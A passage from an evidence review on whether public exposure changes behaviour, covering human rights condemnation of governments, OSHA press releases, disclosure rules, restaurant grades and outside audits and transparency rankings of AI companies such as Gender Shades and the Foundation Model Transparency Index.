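The period Franklin studied may also have been unusually favourable. *The End of Shame* (Albek, 2025) notes that many of the best-known successes, in Latin America and South Africa, came around the end of the Cold War, when international conditions strongly favoured human rights campaigns. China now has the economic and political power to protect a criticised government from the consequences. Economic ties may therefore restrain a government less than they did in the 1980s if its most important tie is to China.

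Schoner (2023), in *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies*, also found a brief improvement. Repressive governments committed fewer of the most severe physical abuses immediately after the UN Human Rights Committee ruled against them, even though its rulings take about four years on average and aren't legally binding. The committee is a panel of independent experts that oversees the main treaty on civil and political rights, and victims can complain to it if their government has agreed to allow this.

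Filing a complaint did not have this effect, and neither did a ruling that cleared the government, so the committee's finding against the government seems to matter. Most of the improvement came from cases in which a civil society group had represented the victim, probably because such groups publicise the result. Governments that let their citizens complain to the committee may be more responsive than others, so it is unclear whether the same would happen in other countries.

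Franklin found that criticism from intergovernmental organisations worked less well than criticism from campaigners, religious groups and foreign governments. The committee Schoner studied may be an exception because its members work much like judges. By contrast, governments ran the old UN Commission, which Hafner-Burton describes as "packed full of despots".

### Switching to other abuses

Albek lists several ways governments escape pressure without stopping abuse. They hand repression over to friendly militias, set up inquiries with no real power, or replace one form of abuse with another. For the last of these, Albek cites a 2019 article by the political scientists Jacqueline DeMeritt and Courtenay Conrad.

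DeMeritt and Conrad tracked killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment in each country, and recorded which of these the UN Commission on Human Rights, and later the Human Rights Council, had condemned. When the UN condemned one abuse, it tended to fall while others tended to rise. Some governments that cut back on one abuse took up as many as three others.

Their explanation is that condemnation makes a particular method more damaging to use without removing the government's reason for using it. The publicity may even strengthen that reason if it weakens the government and encourages its opponents. A government that can't make critics disappear without an outcry may jail them instead.

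The pattern has other possible causes. If the UN tends to condemn an abuse in the year it peaks, that abuse will probably fall back anyway, while abuses that were unusually rare that year will probably rise. A campaign against torture may also bring in investigators who discover disappearances. In years when the UN condemned a country for any of the four abuses, it condemned only one of them 17% of the time. DeMeritt and Conrad describe the result as a correlation and hesitate to call it causal.

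Nigeria shows why yearly scores can't establish whether a government is deliberately switching. General Sani Abacha seized power there in 1993, and his government jailed and shot its critics. In 1995 it hanged the novelist Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight others who had campaigned against the oil industry's damage to the Niger Delta. Amnesty, the Western press and the UN all condemned him. According to Hafner-Burton, Abacha responded with a video and a book called *Not in Our Character*, staged supposedly spontaneous rallies in his support, and held local elections while his forces terrorised people to keep them from voting.

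After Abacha died, voters elected Olusegun Obasanjo, who opened inquiries into past abuses and fired senior military officials. Yet almost 1,000 people died in ethnic and local fighting within a few months of the return to civilian rule. Obasanjo could change laws more easily than he could disarm militias. A dataset would show better political rights and continued violence under both men, but only Abacha was using violence to offset his own reforms.

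### When defiance pays

Rochelle Terman describes how Uganda's anti-homosexuality bill became more popular after Western governments attacked it, which raises the question of how often foreign criticism strengthens the people it is aimed at. In *When does shaming work*, a UChicago News interview about her book *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), she reports that foreign condemnation makes people more nationalistic and more hostile to human rights advocacy, and that leaders who give in then lose support.

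Albek cites survey experiments in which criticism made citizens more supportive of their government and less keen to end the abuse, even when the critics were international campaign groups with no obvious rivalry with the country. The experiments choose at random who reads the criticism, so they avoid the selection effects that trouble the studies of countries. But they measure opinions soon after people read a short text, and a change in opinion may not change what the police do.

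In CISAC's *State shaming often ineffective*, an earlier interview, Terman says that for shaming to succeed, the critic should be a strong ally and both sides should accept the norm in question. The second condition helps explain why shaming failed in Uganda, where donors had plenty of leverage but much of the public didn't accept that the anti-homosexuality bill was wrong. The Ugandan journalist Andrew Mwenda thought President Museveni signed it because of President Obama's public threat. Terman suspects that democracies may be especially prone to defiance, because their leaders depend more on voters who resent foreign pressure. Hafner-Burton's data loosely fit that suspicion, since condemned democracies behaved no better afterward than condemned dictatorships.

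Terman's main example of an ally's influence is Saudi Arabia after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. According to Aloisi's (2024) review of *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, Terman argues that American criticism led the Saudi government to release some dissidents, and that more pressure would have won more reforms. The United States held back because it valued the alliance. By contrast, when Western governments condemned Iran for sentencing Sakineh Mohammadi Ashtiani to death by stoning, Iran replied that the United States also executes people. These two cases are only illustrations, and Saudi Arabia may have had other reasons to release the prisoners.

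Leaders also condemn rivals to please voters at home or to damage the rival's standing, whether or not they expect it to help the victims. In Public Seminar, Terman concludes that condemnation is most common where it is least likely to work. An average over all condemnations would therefore understate what an ally's condemnation could achieve. This affects Hafner-Burton's averages less, because they cover condemnations by Amnesty, magazines and the UN rather than by individual governments.

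Local activists can suffer for a campaign they don't control. In 2002, campaigners around the world tried to save Amina Lawal, a Nigerian woman sentenced to death by stoning for adultery. Aloisi reports that the campaign spread incorrect information about the case and stereotyped Nigerian and Muslim culture. Some Nigerians accused local human rights groups of helping to spread it and retaliated against them. The groups asked the campaigners abroad to stop.

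### Reprisals against people who complain

Murdie and Davis found, as did Schoner, that local groups make condemnation more effective, but a government can punish these groups much more easily than it can punish Amnesty. In *The Backlash Against Civil Society Participation in International Organizations*, Steinert and Smidt (2025) asked whether governments punish local groups after complaints to the UN's special procedures, independent experts who each cover a country or a subject such as torture. Anyone can complain to these experts, who may then write to the government. The UN publishes the letters, which normally name the victims and the organisations that spoke up for them.

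A government that reads such a letter learns which critics are determined enough to go to the UN. Punishing those critics discourages others from complaining, and the UN has little capacity to check on the critics afterward. Algeria banned one of its oldest human rights organisations for submitting what it called false information to the experts.

Steinert and Smidt first compared countries between 2011 and 2022. Because worsening repression could itself prompt letters, they used staff turnover among the experts as an instrument. Newly appointed experts send fewer letters while they learn the job, and their appointment shouldn't otherwise affect how a government treats activists. They estimated that each additional letter increased repression of civil society groups by 6.5% of a standard deviation in the ratings. That is about six times the average change when an armed conflict breaks out,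 which seems implausibly large for one letter. Staff turnover is also the same for every country in a given year, so other worldwide changes could distort the estimate.

Steinert and Smidt then surveyed 485 organisations in 15 countries that the letters had named, but only 66 replied. Several said the government had become more repressive after their complaint, and none said it had become less so. The organisations also rated their relations with the government for each year. The ratings fell after a letter named the organisation, but the drop was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

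The most direct evidence comes from India, where Steinert and Smidt searched newspapers for official action against all 70 organisations that the letters named between 2010 and 2022. Organisations were more likely to face repression after a letter had named them. In 27 cases the letter and the repression fell in the same year, so they checked the order month by month and got a similar result. But India's government was cracking down on such groups more generally during this period, and because the years after a letter are also the later years, that crackdown could account for some of the increase. Newspapers may also cover a group more closely once the UN has mentioned it.

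The tests have different weaknesses but similar results, so it's reasonable to believe that some governments punish complainants. Steinert and Smidt found the pattern in democracies as well as dictatorships. This pattern need not contradict Schoner's finding, because a government could torture fewer prisoners for a while after a ruling but harass the group that publicised it, which would weaken the group before the next case.

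Steinert and Smidt want the UN to withhold names by default. But no one can request a prisoner's release in a letter that doesn't name the prisoner, and Schoner thinks the rulings get part of their force from personal stories.

### The threat matters more than the condemnation

Kaire's argument about governments that never start abusing people suggests a more favorable reading of these results. Kaire estimates in an OpenGlobalRights article that monitoring, which makes condemnation more likely, cut the chance of new abuses by 30% in many countries. About 85% of countries showed a statistically significant improvement as monitoring increased.

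Kaire also looked separately at torture that leaves scars and at stealth torture, which torturers design to leave no trace. Both kinds were about 60% lower in countries near the top of the range for monitoring than in countries near the bottom. If monitoring merely taught torturers to hide their work, stealth torture should be more common where there is more monitoring. More monitors should also find more of whatever torture there is, so the true difference could be larger. But brutal governments may be the ones that keep monitors out, so monitoring probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

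Monitoring can deter a government only if that government expects condemnation to follow and to hurt it. Kaire therefore doesn't advise campaigners to document abuses and keep quiet about them. A condemnation that doesn't change its target's behavior may still remind other governments what they would face for similar abuses.

### Conditions for success

The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Naming and shaming* reviews 23 reports on whether condemnation helps prevent mass atrocities. Only two deal with mass atrocities themselves. The others cover related outcomes, such as killings of civilians, human rights violations and the return of conflict. The museum describes the findings as mixed, meaning that the reports disagree about whether condemnation works. It also found limited evidence on which factors make condemnation effective, so any list of those factors is provisional.

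The condition for success with the widest support is that the government needs something from its critics or from others who might join them. Franklin's work on economic ties, Murdie and Davis's on third parties and Terman's on allies all fit this, as does Jo and Simmons's finding that ICC membership mattered most for governments that relied on aid. But Uganda needed its donors and defied them anyway. Losing outside support has to hurt the leader more than refusing helps at home, and refusing probably helps most when the public sees nothing wrong with the conduct.

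Pressure also has to last. Franklin and Schoner both found gains that soon faded. But monitoring, which Kaire found more effective than condemnation, continues between campaigns. Local groups can help keep up the pressure, but only if the government doesn't shut them down.

Finally, critics have to watch for abuses other than the one they condemned. Hafner-Burton found improvement in one area alongside deterioration in another, as did DeMeritt and Conrad. Campaigners against disappearances could count a fall in disappearances as a success while the same government imprisoned more people.

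## Does exposing companies make them behave better?

Companies should be easier to expose than governments. Safety inspectors have access to factories that Amnesty doesn't have to secret prisons, so researchers have better records of what changed. Customers and workers can also leave a company more easily than citizens can leave a country. Even so, the effects of exposure vary almost as much for companies as for governments. The strongest evidence that exposure works comes from a few years in which American officials publicised large fines for unsafe workplaces.

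### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety rules in just over half of the American states, and state agencies do the same job in the others. In 2016, OSHA and these agencies inspected fewer than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they covered, and most fines were small. Fear of a fine alone should therefore deter few employers.

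Some of OSHA's regional offices had long issued press releases about large fines, while others hardly ever did. In April 2009, for example, OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275, and the local newspaper reported it the same day, with details such as missing guardrails. The next month, OSHA's headquarters told every region to issue a release whenever a fine reached a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. Only about 1% of inspections led to fines that large. The releases went to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA never announced the cutoff, so employers had no reason to negotiate a fine down to just below it.

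Johnson compared workplaces within 5 kilometres of firms fined just above the cutoff with those near firms fined just below it, looking only at workplaces in the same industry as the fined firm. Over the next three years, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per visit near the firms fined just above the cutoff. But regional offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a release by only 24 percentage points. If the extra releases caused the whole drop, each one reduced violations by about 0.40 / 0.24 = 1.7 per visit, or 73% of the 2.3 that inspectors would otherwise have found.

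The margin of error runs from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, so the true effect could be much smaller than 73%, though it is unlikely to be zero. In Johnson's 2017 draft, false cutoffs at other amounts showed no effect. Before 2009, only the offices covering New England and the Southeast used the $40,000 cutoff, and neighbouring firms improved only in those regions. If something other than publicity, such as closer attention from inspectors at $40,000, had caused the improvement, firms in the other regions should have improved too.

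The effect weakened with distance but didn't disappear. Within 50 kilometres, a release cut violations by about 30%. The improvement began within six months and was still visible in the third year. According to the 2017 draft, firms in other industries didn't change at any distance, probably because a restaurant owner learns little from a story about a sawmill.

Violations measure danger only indirectly, so Johnson also counted inspections that followed a death or the hospitalisation of at least three workers. Over three years, there were 0.13 fewer of these near firms just above the cutoff, a drop of 47%. This is the effect of crossing the cutoff, which only sometimes led to a press release, so the effect of a release itself would be larger. However, such accidents are rare, averaging about 0.28 in each group of neighbouring firms, and the result is only just statistically significant.

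### One press release or 210 inspections?

The study's best-known estimate is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the improvement from one press release. Johnson explained the calculation to the magazine *Safety+Health*. In the three years after a typical release, OSHA inspected firms in the same industry within 50 kilometres about 311 times and found about 30% fewer violations. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected firm by 48%. These rounded figures give 311 × 0.30 / 0.48 ≈ 194 inspections, close to the published 210.

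The number depends heavily on choices in the calculation. The 2017 draft counted only firms within 5 kilometres and arrived at "at least 40" inspections. The earlier research estimated the effect of an inspection at 28% to 48%, and with 28% the release would equal about 333 inspections. The comparison also counts only the improvement at the inspected firm, although neighbours might hear about an inspection without a press release. Releases can't replace inspections altogether, because inspections find the violations that releases publicise.

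The evidence that firms improved after OSHA named them is weaker than the evidence that their neighbours did. Johnson found that firms just above the cutoff had 1.4 fewer violations at later inspections than firms just below it, which averaged 2.5. But when he left out inspections triggered by a complaint, referral or accident, the difference was about 0.6 and could easily have been due to chance. The named firms may have improved too, but the study mainly supports general deterrence.

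### Why did the neighbours improve?

A press release could change an employer's behaviour by making OSHA seem more active, showing which hazards inspectors care about, or increasing the employer's fear of bad publicity. Johnson favours the last explanation and thinks employers worry most about how their own workers would react.

The main evidence comes from comparing places with strong and weak unions. In counties with strong unions, a release cut violations at firms within 10 kilometres by about 1.8 per inspection, while violations did not change in counties with weak ones. The same split appeared between states without right-to-work laws and states with them. These laws weaken unions by banning contracts that make every worker pay union fees. Workers who read about a dangerous factory nearby can get their own employer to make repairs only if it has some reason to listen to them.

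But counties with strong unions also differ in their industries, wages and politics, any of which might affect how employers respond to bad publicity. Duke University gives an example of pressure from a customer. Starbucks ended its relationship with a flavouring manufacturer a week after an OSHA release described widespread violations there. Lawyers also told a former head of OSHA that their clients feared a press release naming them more than a fine.

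The evidence against the other explanations is less convincing. Johnson reasoned that if managers were learning what inspectors cared about, they would mostly fix the hazards that the release described. Those hazards and all others each fell by 0.22 per inspection. But the hazards in the release were rarer to begin with, so they fell by 25% and the others by 15%. That difference could be due to chance, but managers may also have done some learning.

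Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, doubted Johnson's result because so many things affect safety. The cutoff design addresses most of that objection. Foulke also pointed out a gap in the policy: a firm with 100 minor violations and a small total fine would escape publicity. The first Trump administration ended the policy, so nobody can check whether the effect would have faded as employers got used to the stories.

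### Companies that report on themselves

OSHA's releases came from a regulator, but many disclosure rules make organisations publish their own failures, which gives them more room to choose what people see. Since 1998, American water suppliers have had to produce a yearly report that tells customers about any violations of drinking water standards. Those serving 500 people or fewer need only provide it on request. Larger suppliers must publish it, for instance in a local newspaper. Those serving at least 10,000 people must mail it, and those serving at least 100,000 must also put it online.

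*The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 drinking water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. It estimated that larger suppliers, which had to mail their reports to customers, cut total violations by 30% to 44%. The Transparency Policy Project reports that severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%.

A later national study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022), matched suppliers above each size threshold with similar ones below it, using data from 1990 to 2001. Health violations fell by about 33% after suppliers had to start writing reports, and the improvement lasted for at least the first four years. Mailing the reports or putting them online added little, and even that small benefit appeared only in some versions of the analysis. Because suppliers of every size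 had to start in the same year, and the law that required the reports also changed other water rules, the fall is harder to attribute to the reports when it doesn't depend on how they reached people.

Fear of losing customers is unlikely to explain the improvement. Nearly all the suppliers are local monopolies, and most are public or non-profit. A household that switched to bottled water for drinking would still pay almost the same water bill, since most tap water is used for things like washing and flushing. If political pressure had caused the improvement, its size should have varied with residents' income or party, but it didn't. Baker and colleagues think it more likely that suppliers learned from measuring and writing up their own performance and changed how they worked, though the study had no data on those changes. If so, the reports prevented harm by helping suppliers improve rather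 than by deterring them.

They also checked whether suppliers had reduced one kind of violation by increasing another. Suppliers can kill more microbes by adding more disinfectant, but that creates by-products that may cause cancer, and customers worry less about those than about stomach bugs. Violations for by-products didn't rise as violations for microbes fell. Concealment is harder to rule out. Earlier research had found that some suppliers timed or chose their water samples to avoid detecting a violation, and checking for this nationally would have meant going through paper records for more than 46,000 suppliers. Some of the 33% drop could therefore come from selective sampling rather than cleaner water.

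A 2010 American law requires companies that operate mines to include their safety violations, legal actions and deaths in their financial reports, according to *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) by the SEC, which regulates American financial markets. The government's mine safety agency already published these records, so the rule mostly moved them to where investors would see them, which makes it a test of whether the place of publication matters. In 2017 the accounting researcher Hans Christensen and three colleagues compared mines whose owners reported to the SEC with mines whose owners didn't. Safety citations and injuries fell at the mines with reporting owners relative to the others. Labour productivity also fell, which suggests that the owners gave up some output to improve safety. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since companies that report to the SEC tend to be larger.

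### Telling people about stolen data

By the end of 2009, 45 American states required organisations to tell people when someone had stolen or might have stolen their personal data. Lawmakers hoped that the embarrassment would make companies protect data better. Counting breaches can't show whether it did, because the laws also led organisations to disclose more of them.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, looked at identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. States adopted the laws in different years, which let them compare states with and without a law while allowing for nationwide trends. They estimated that a law reduced identity theft from breaches by 5.7% on average. They found no sign that states with more identity theft had passed laws sooner, which would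 have distorted the comparison. An earlier version of the paper, with data up to 2007, found a reduction of only 2%, as Schneier noted in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

Even if the laws caused the whole fall, that doesn't show that companies behaved better. A person who gets a letter about stolen data can cancel a card or block new credit, which stops the thief from profiting even if the company's security is as bad as before. The study can't separate the effect of these precautions from that of better security.

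Kesari (2022), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, found that the details of a notification law mattered more than whether a state had one. He compared each state with a combination of other states whose identity theft reports had previously followed a similar trend. Requiring companies to tell only consumers had little effect, as did letting victims sue. Requiring companies to tell state regulators as well cut identity theft reports by about 10%. Laws that made companies report even low-risk breaches raised identity theft reports by 4%. People who get too many warnings may stop reading them, as critics of the laws had predicted. The extra letters may also have prompted more people to report thefts.

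Customers may not punish a breached company much. In September 2014 the journalist Brian Krebs revealed that hackers had broken into the American home improvement chain Home Depot, which later estimated that they had stolen 56 million card numbers. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) used one large bank's records of debit card purchases at 302 Home Depot stores. They reasoned that angry customers could easily leave only if there was a store nearby owned by Home Depot's main rival, Lowe's. So they compared the 188 stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with the 114 that didn't, over twenty weeks around the news.

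Sales and visits at stores near a Lowe's didn't fall relative to the other stores. The estimate for sales is too imprecise to rule out a drop of 15%, but the one for visits makes a drop of more than about 5% unlikely. Home Depot seems to have expected this, since its warning to investors that month listed legal and repair costs but not lost customers. Hydari and colleagues conclude that disclosure laws may be ineffective because the threat they rely on is empty. One retailer over a few months can't establish that, and people may react differently to a breach of medical records, for example. But the result is a reason not to assume that S in the inequality is large just because a story makes headlines.

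### Restaurant grades

Restaurant grades long looked like the best example of disclosure working on customers. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county passed a rule, effective January 1998, requiring restaurants to display a card with the grade from their latest hygiene inspection.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that hygiene grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. Inspectors might have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for illnesses caused by food. These fell by 20% relative to the rest of California, and admissions for other digestive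 illnesses didn't follow the same pattern.

Almost 30 places around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and someone cited the finding about illness in 61% of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. But Ho and colleagues found a problem with that finding, which relied on Jin and Leslie's illness data starting in 1995. Data going back to 1983 showed that Southern California had the state's largest salmonella outbreak shortly before grading began, and that hospital admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since 1994. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found nearly the same "effect" there.

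Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that illness in Los Angeles still fell compared with central and northern California, but conceded that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. The grades probably had little effect on illness, because the end of the outbreak explains the fall in both Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California. The Los Angeles cards might have led restaurants in nearby counties to clean up too, which would hide a real benefit, but the outbreak explanation doesn't require that assumption.

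Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, and other evidence also indicates that diners respond to grades. When the review site Yelp posted San Francisco's hygiene scores, intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell 12% relative to the others, according to *Digitizing Disclosure*. An alert on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by another 9% and made a second alert less likely. But grades can improve without kitchens getting cleaner, for example when an inspector wants to avoid arguing with owners. The Transparency Policy Project reports grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by New York's inspectors.

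### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

Report cards on heart surgeons and hospitals show that publishing scores can do harm. In 2003 the economist David Dranove and colleagues concluded that these cards left patients worse off overall. Ho and colleagues attribute this to patient selection, since doctors could improve their scores by choosing healthier patients.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients who each have a 1% risk of dying and 20 who each have a 10% risk. The expected death rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon turns away the 20 riskier patients, the expected rate drops to 1% although the surgeon is no more skilful, and the people who most needed the operation may not get it. Publishers can adjust the scores for age and known illnesses, but a surgeon who examines a patient will notice risks that the adjustment leaves out. This is a form of displacement, because the harm moves to patients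 who aren't counted in the published rate.

### What separates the successes from the failures

OSHA's releases had advantages that other kinds of exposure often lack. The violation was clear because the firm had broken an existing rule, and an inspector rather than the company had established the facts. The story appeared in local papers and trade publications, where it reached people who could act on it. A manager who read that another factory had been fined for missing guardrails could check the guardrails in their own factory that afternoon.

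British modern slavery statements have almost none of these advantages. Under a 2015 law, companies with an annual turnover of at least £36 million must publish a yearly statement on what they have done to keep slavery out of their business and supply chains. Companies write their own statements, nobody checks them against the facts, and the law allows a company to say that it has taken no steps. Statements can differ so much in form that a reader can't tell which company has the worse record. A 2019 review for the British government found that many companies weren't complying even with these requirements.

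Independent checks, simple scores and customers who can act on them don't guarantee that exposure works, and it sometimes works without them. Water suppliers test their own water, and their customers can't go elsewhere, yet exposure apparently cut violations by a third. The suppliers did have a clear legal standard to measure themselves against, which companies writing slavery statements lack. Restaurant grades had an independent inspector, a simple score and customers who read it at the door, but most of the evidence that the grades made people healthier has not held up.

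Comparable measures help only if the easiest way to improve the number is to improve the conduct. It is hard for a company to pretend it has fixed a missing guardrail when an inspector will check. A surgeon can much more easily improve a death rate by choosing lower-risk patients, and the temptation to do so grows as people pay more attention to the number.

Exposure also has to reach people who can hurt the company, and these often aren't its customers. In the studies above, the pressure seems to have come from workers with strong unions, regulators who received breach notices and possibly investors in mines. Romanosky and colleagues cite similar evidence on pollution. After the American government began publishing factories' toxic emissions, the firms whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions the most, though the dirtiest firms may also have had the easiest cuts.

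Publicity can also lose its audience. Johnson found larger effects in places with small local newspapers, which were more likely than big ones to cover a press release. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, the decline of unions and local news could weaken the policy if OSHA tried it again.

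## Do AI companies change when outsiders test or rank them?

The AI research most like Johnson's study of OSHA press releases is a follow-up to Gender Shades, an audit of programs that guess gender from a photograph. In May 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru tested IBM's program, Microsoft's, and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii, on photographs of members of parliament from six countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. That December the companies received the paper with the company names removed. In February 2018 *The New York Times* reported the results, and the published paper named all three companies.

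Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, were the first to directly test whether naming AI companies changes their products. On 21 August 2018, they ran the Gender Shades photographs through new programs from the three companies that study had named. They also tested programs from two companies Gender Shades had not covered, Amazon and the small face-recognition company Kairos. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies. The error rates for this group were 31.37% at Amazon and 22.50% at Kairos.

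The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each program's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in February 2018? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

In 2018 the unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, performed about as well as the named ones had in 2017. But Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 results for the unnamed companies, so they couldn't tell whether those two had also improved. If every company's program was improving at the same rate, naming companies would have had no effect.

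The missing baseline probably matters less than it seems. IBM improved least of the three, by 17.7 points. To match that, Amazon would have had to start with an error rate of about 49% for darker-skinned women, roughly the rate of random guessing. Kairos would have had to start at about 40%, which is also higher than the rate for any of the named companies. Both are possible, but it's more likely that the named companies improved faster.

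It is harder to say why the named companies improved. Only five companies were involved, and Raji and Buolamwini didn't choose the last two at random. They picked Amazon because it was promoting its program to the police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades. The named companies were also the only ones that had received their own results. Amazon's staff could read the study from February 2018 onward, but they would have had to run the test themselves to learn Amazon's score. The named companies may therefore have improved because they were embarrassed, or simply because they knew their scores.

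The timing suggests publicity wasn't the whole reason. IBM took 66 days to release a new version, while Microsoft and Face++ took about six months. IBM already had new results to show when the study became public, so it must have started work after the private notice in December. It may have hurried because it knew publication was coming, which would fit Kaire's view that the threat matters more than the condemnation. Raji and Buolamwini also think that naming several competitors at once made each reluctant to be the one that hadn't fixed the problem.

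Kairos's chief executive, Melissa Doval, said the company had released a new algorithm that October, inspired by the research, according to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*. The study had tested Kairos in August, so its figures don't reflect the new algorithm.

### Better products or better scores?

It mattered that outsiders repeated the test, because IBM's own version of the audit gave a much lower error rate for darker-skinned women. IBM reported 3.46%, counting only the guesses about which its program was more than 99% confident, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%.

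Companies might also have trained their programs to do well on this kind of photograph. Raji and Buolamwini hadn't shared the photographs with them, but the original paper described the set in enough detail for a company to rebuild it. The improvement was also limited to one narrow task, guessing gender. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested how well 189 algorithms could tell whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. A false match can be much more harmful than a wrong guess about gender, since the police may arrest the wrong person.

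IBM tried to fix the problem by training on more varied faces, but it built a face-recognition dataset from photographs on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in one. This resembles displacement, although IBM was probably careless about consent rather than trying to hide anything.

In June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its program for at least a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to the police until Congress passed a law governing it. Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* reports that Microsoft later announced it would retire gender classification. The protests probably explain the timing better than the Gender Shades audit, which was then two years old. But campaigners had cited the audit as evidence, including in a letter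 that Amazon shareholders signed asking the company to stop selling face recognition to the police.

Those earlier programs did one simple task, and anyone with the photographs and the correct answers could score them. Outsiders who want to compare today's general-purpose models have mostly tried to rank the companies instead.

### Scoring what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on how much they reveal. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, on which companies build other products. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities give a developer one point for each of 100 criteria it meets, such as disclosing how much computing power it used or how it protects whistleblowers.

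In the first edition, in October 2023, the raters searched for public information on ten companies. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54. For the second edition, in May 2024, they kept the same criteria but asked companies to submit reports about themselves. Fourteen did. The average rose to 58 and the highest score to 85.

Much of that rise came from facts that the companies disclosed to the raters and allowed them to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies revealed new information on 16.6 criteria on average. Assuming each of those earned a point, the average score would have been about 41 without them, not far above the 2023 figure. Some of the new information was fairly trivial, such as several companies' statements that they didn't use human labour to create training data. But several also disclosed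 for the first time how much computing power their main models had needed.

The third edition, in December 2025, seemed to undo this progress. The average score fell 17 points from the year before, to about 41. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

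Roughly half of the 17-point fall comes from four companies that were new to the index in 2025 and scored poorly: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the average would have been about 49.

The other half has more than one cause. Five of the companies scored in 2024 were not scored in 2025, which also affects the average. The raters changed the test too, keeping only 9 of the 100 criteria, adapting 36 and writing 55 new ones. Some criteria became stricter. A company used to be able to earn a point for the vague statement that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for. Other criteria became more lenient, for example by asking about a developer's five largest data sources instead of all of them. Comparing scores on the nine unchanged criteria would be fairer, but nine are too few to show much.

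Harder criteria can't explain all of the decline. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed its model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Seven of the nine companies that the raters scored in both years lost points, but the drop was small for most of them. The median change was a loss of five or six points. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral, a French developer, lost 37, while IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, improved substantially.

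Companies also became less willing to take part. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One that declined said its staff were too busy, and another said it wasn't really an AI developer. The raters can still score a company that refuses by using public documents, as they did for six companies in 2025. But refusing can lower its score, because the raters don't get the facts that only the company knows. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain some of the fall in its score.

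Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that the leading developers are disclosing less. The report comes from the same university as the transparency scores and may draw on them, so it may not be independent evidence.

### Who cares about a transparency score?

The index seems to change what companies publish. In 2025 the raters sent every company a draft of its scores and invited corrections. Companies clarified or added information on about 19 criteria each, and their scores rose by almost 10 points on average. Wan and colleagues also credit the index with getting some companies to say how they protect their models from theft. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to secure their models had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed enough to earn the point. But the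 two studies covered different groups of companies, and a company that now describes its security may have had the same security all along.

The highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. A bank that builds a service on someone else's model takes on some of the model's legal and technical risks, so it has a reason to ask where the training data came from, which someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday probably doesn't. This fits the idea that exposure works through an audience that can penalize the company, though a company that was already open might also find it easier to attract business customers.

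Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. If so, the index mostly deters companies from being conspicuously bad. It doesn't deter all of them, since xAI was already one of the leading developers when it scored 14.

### Grading safety

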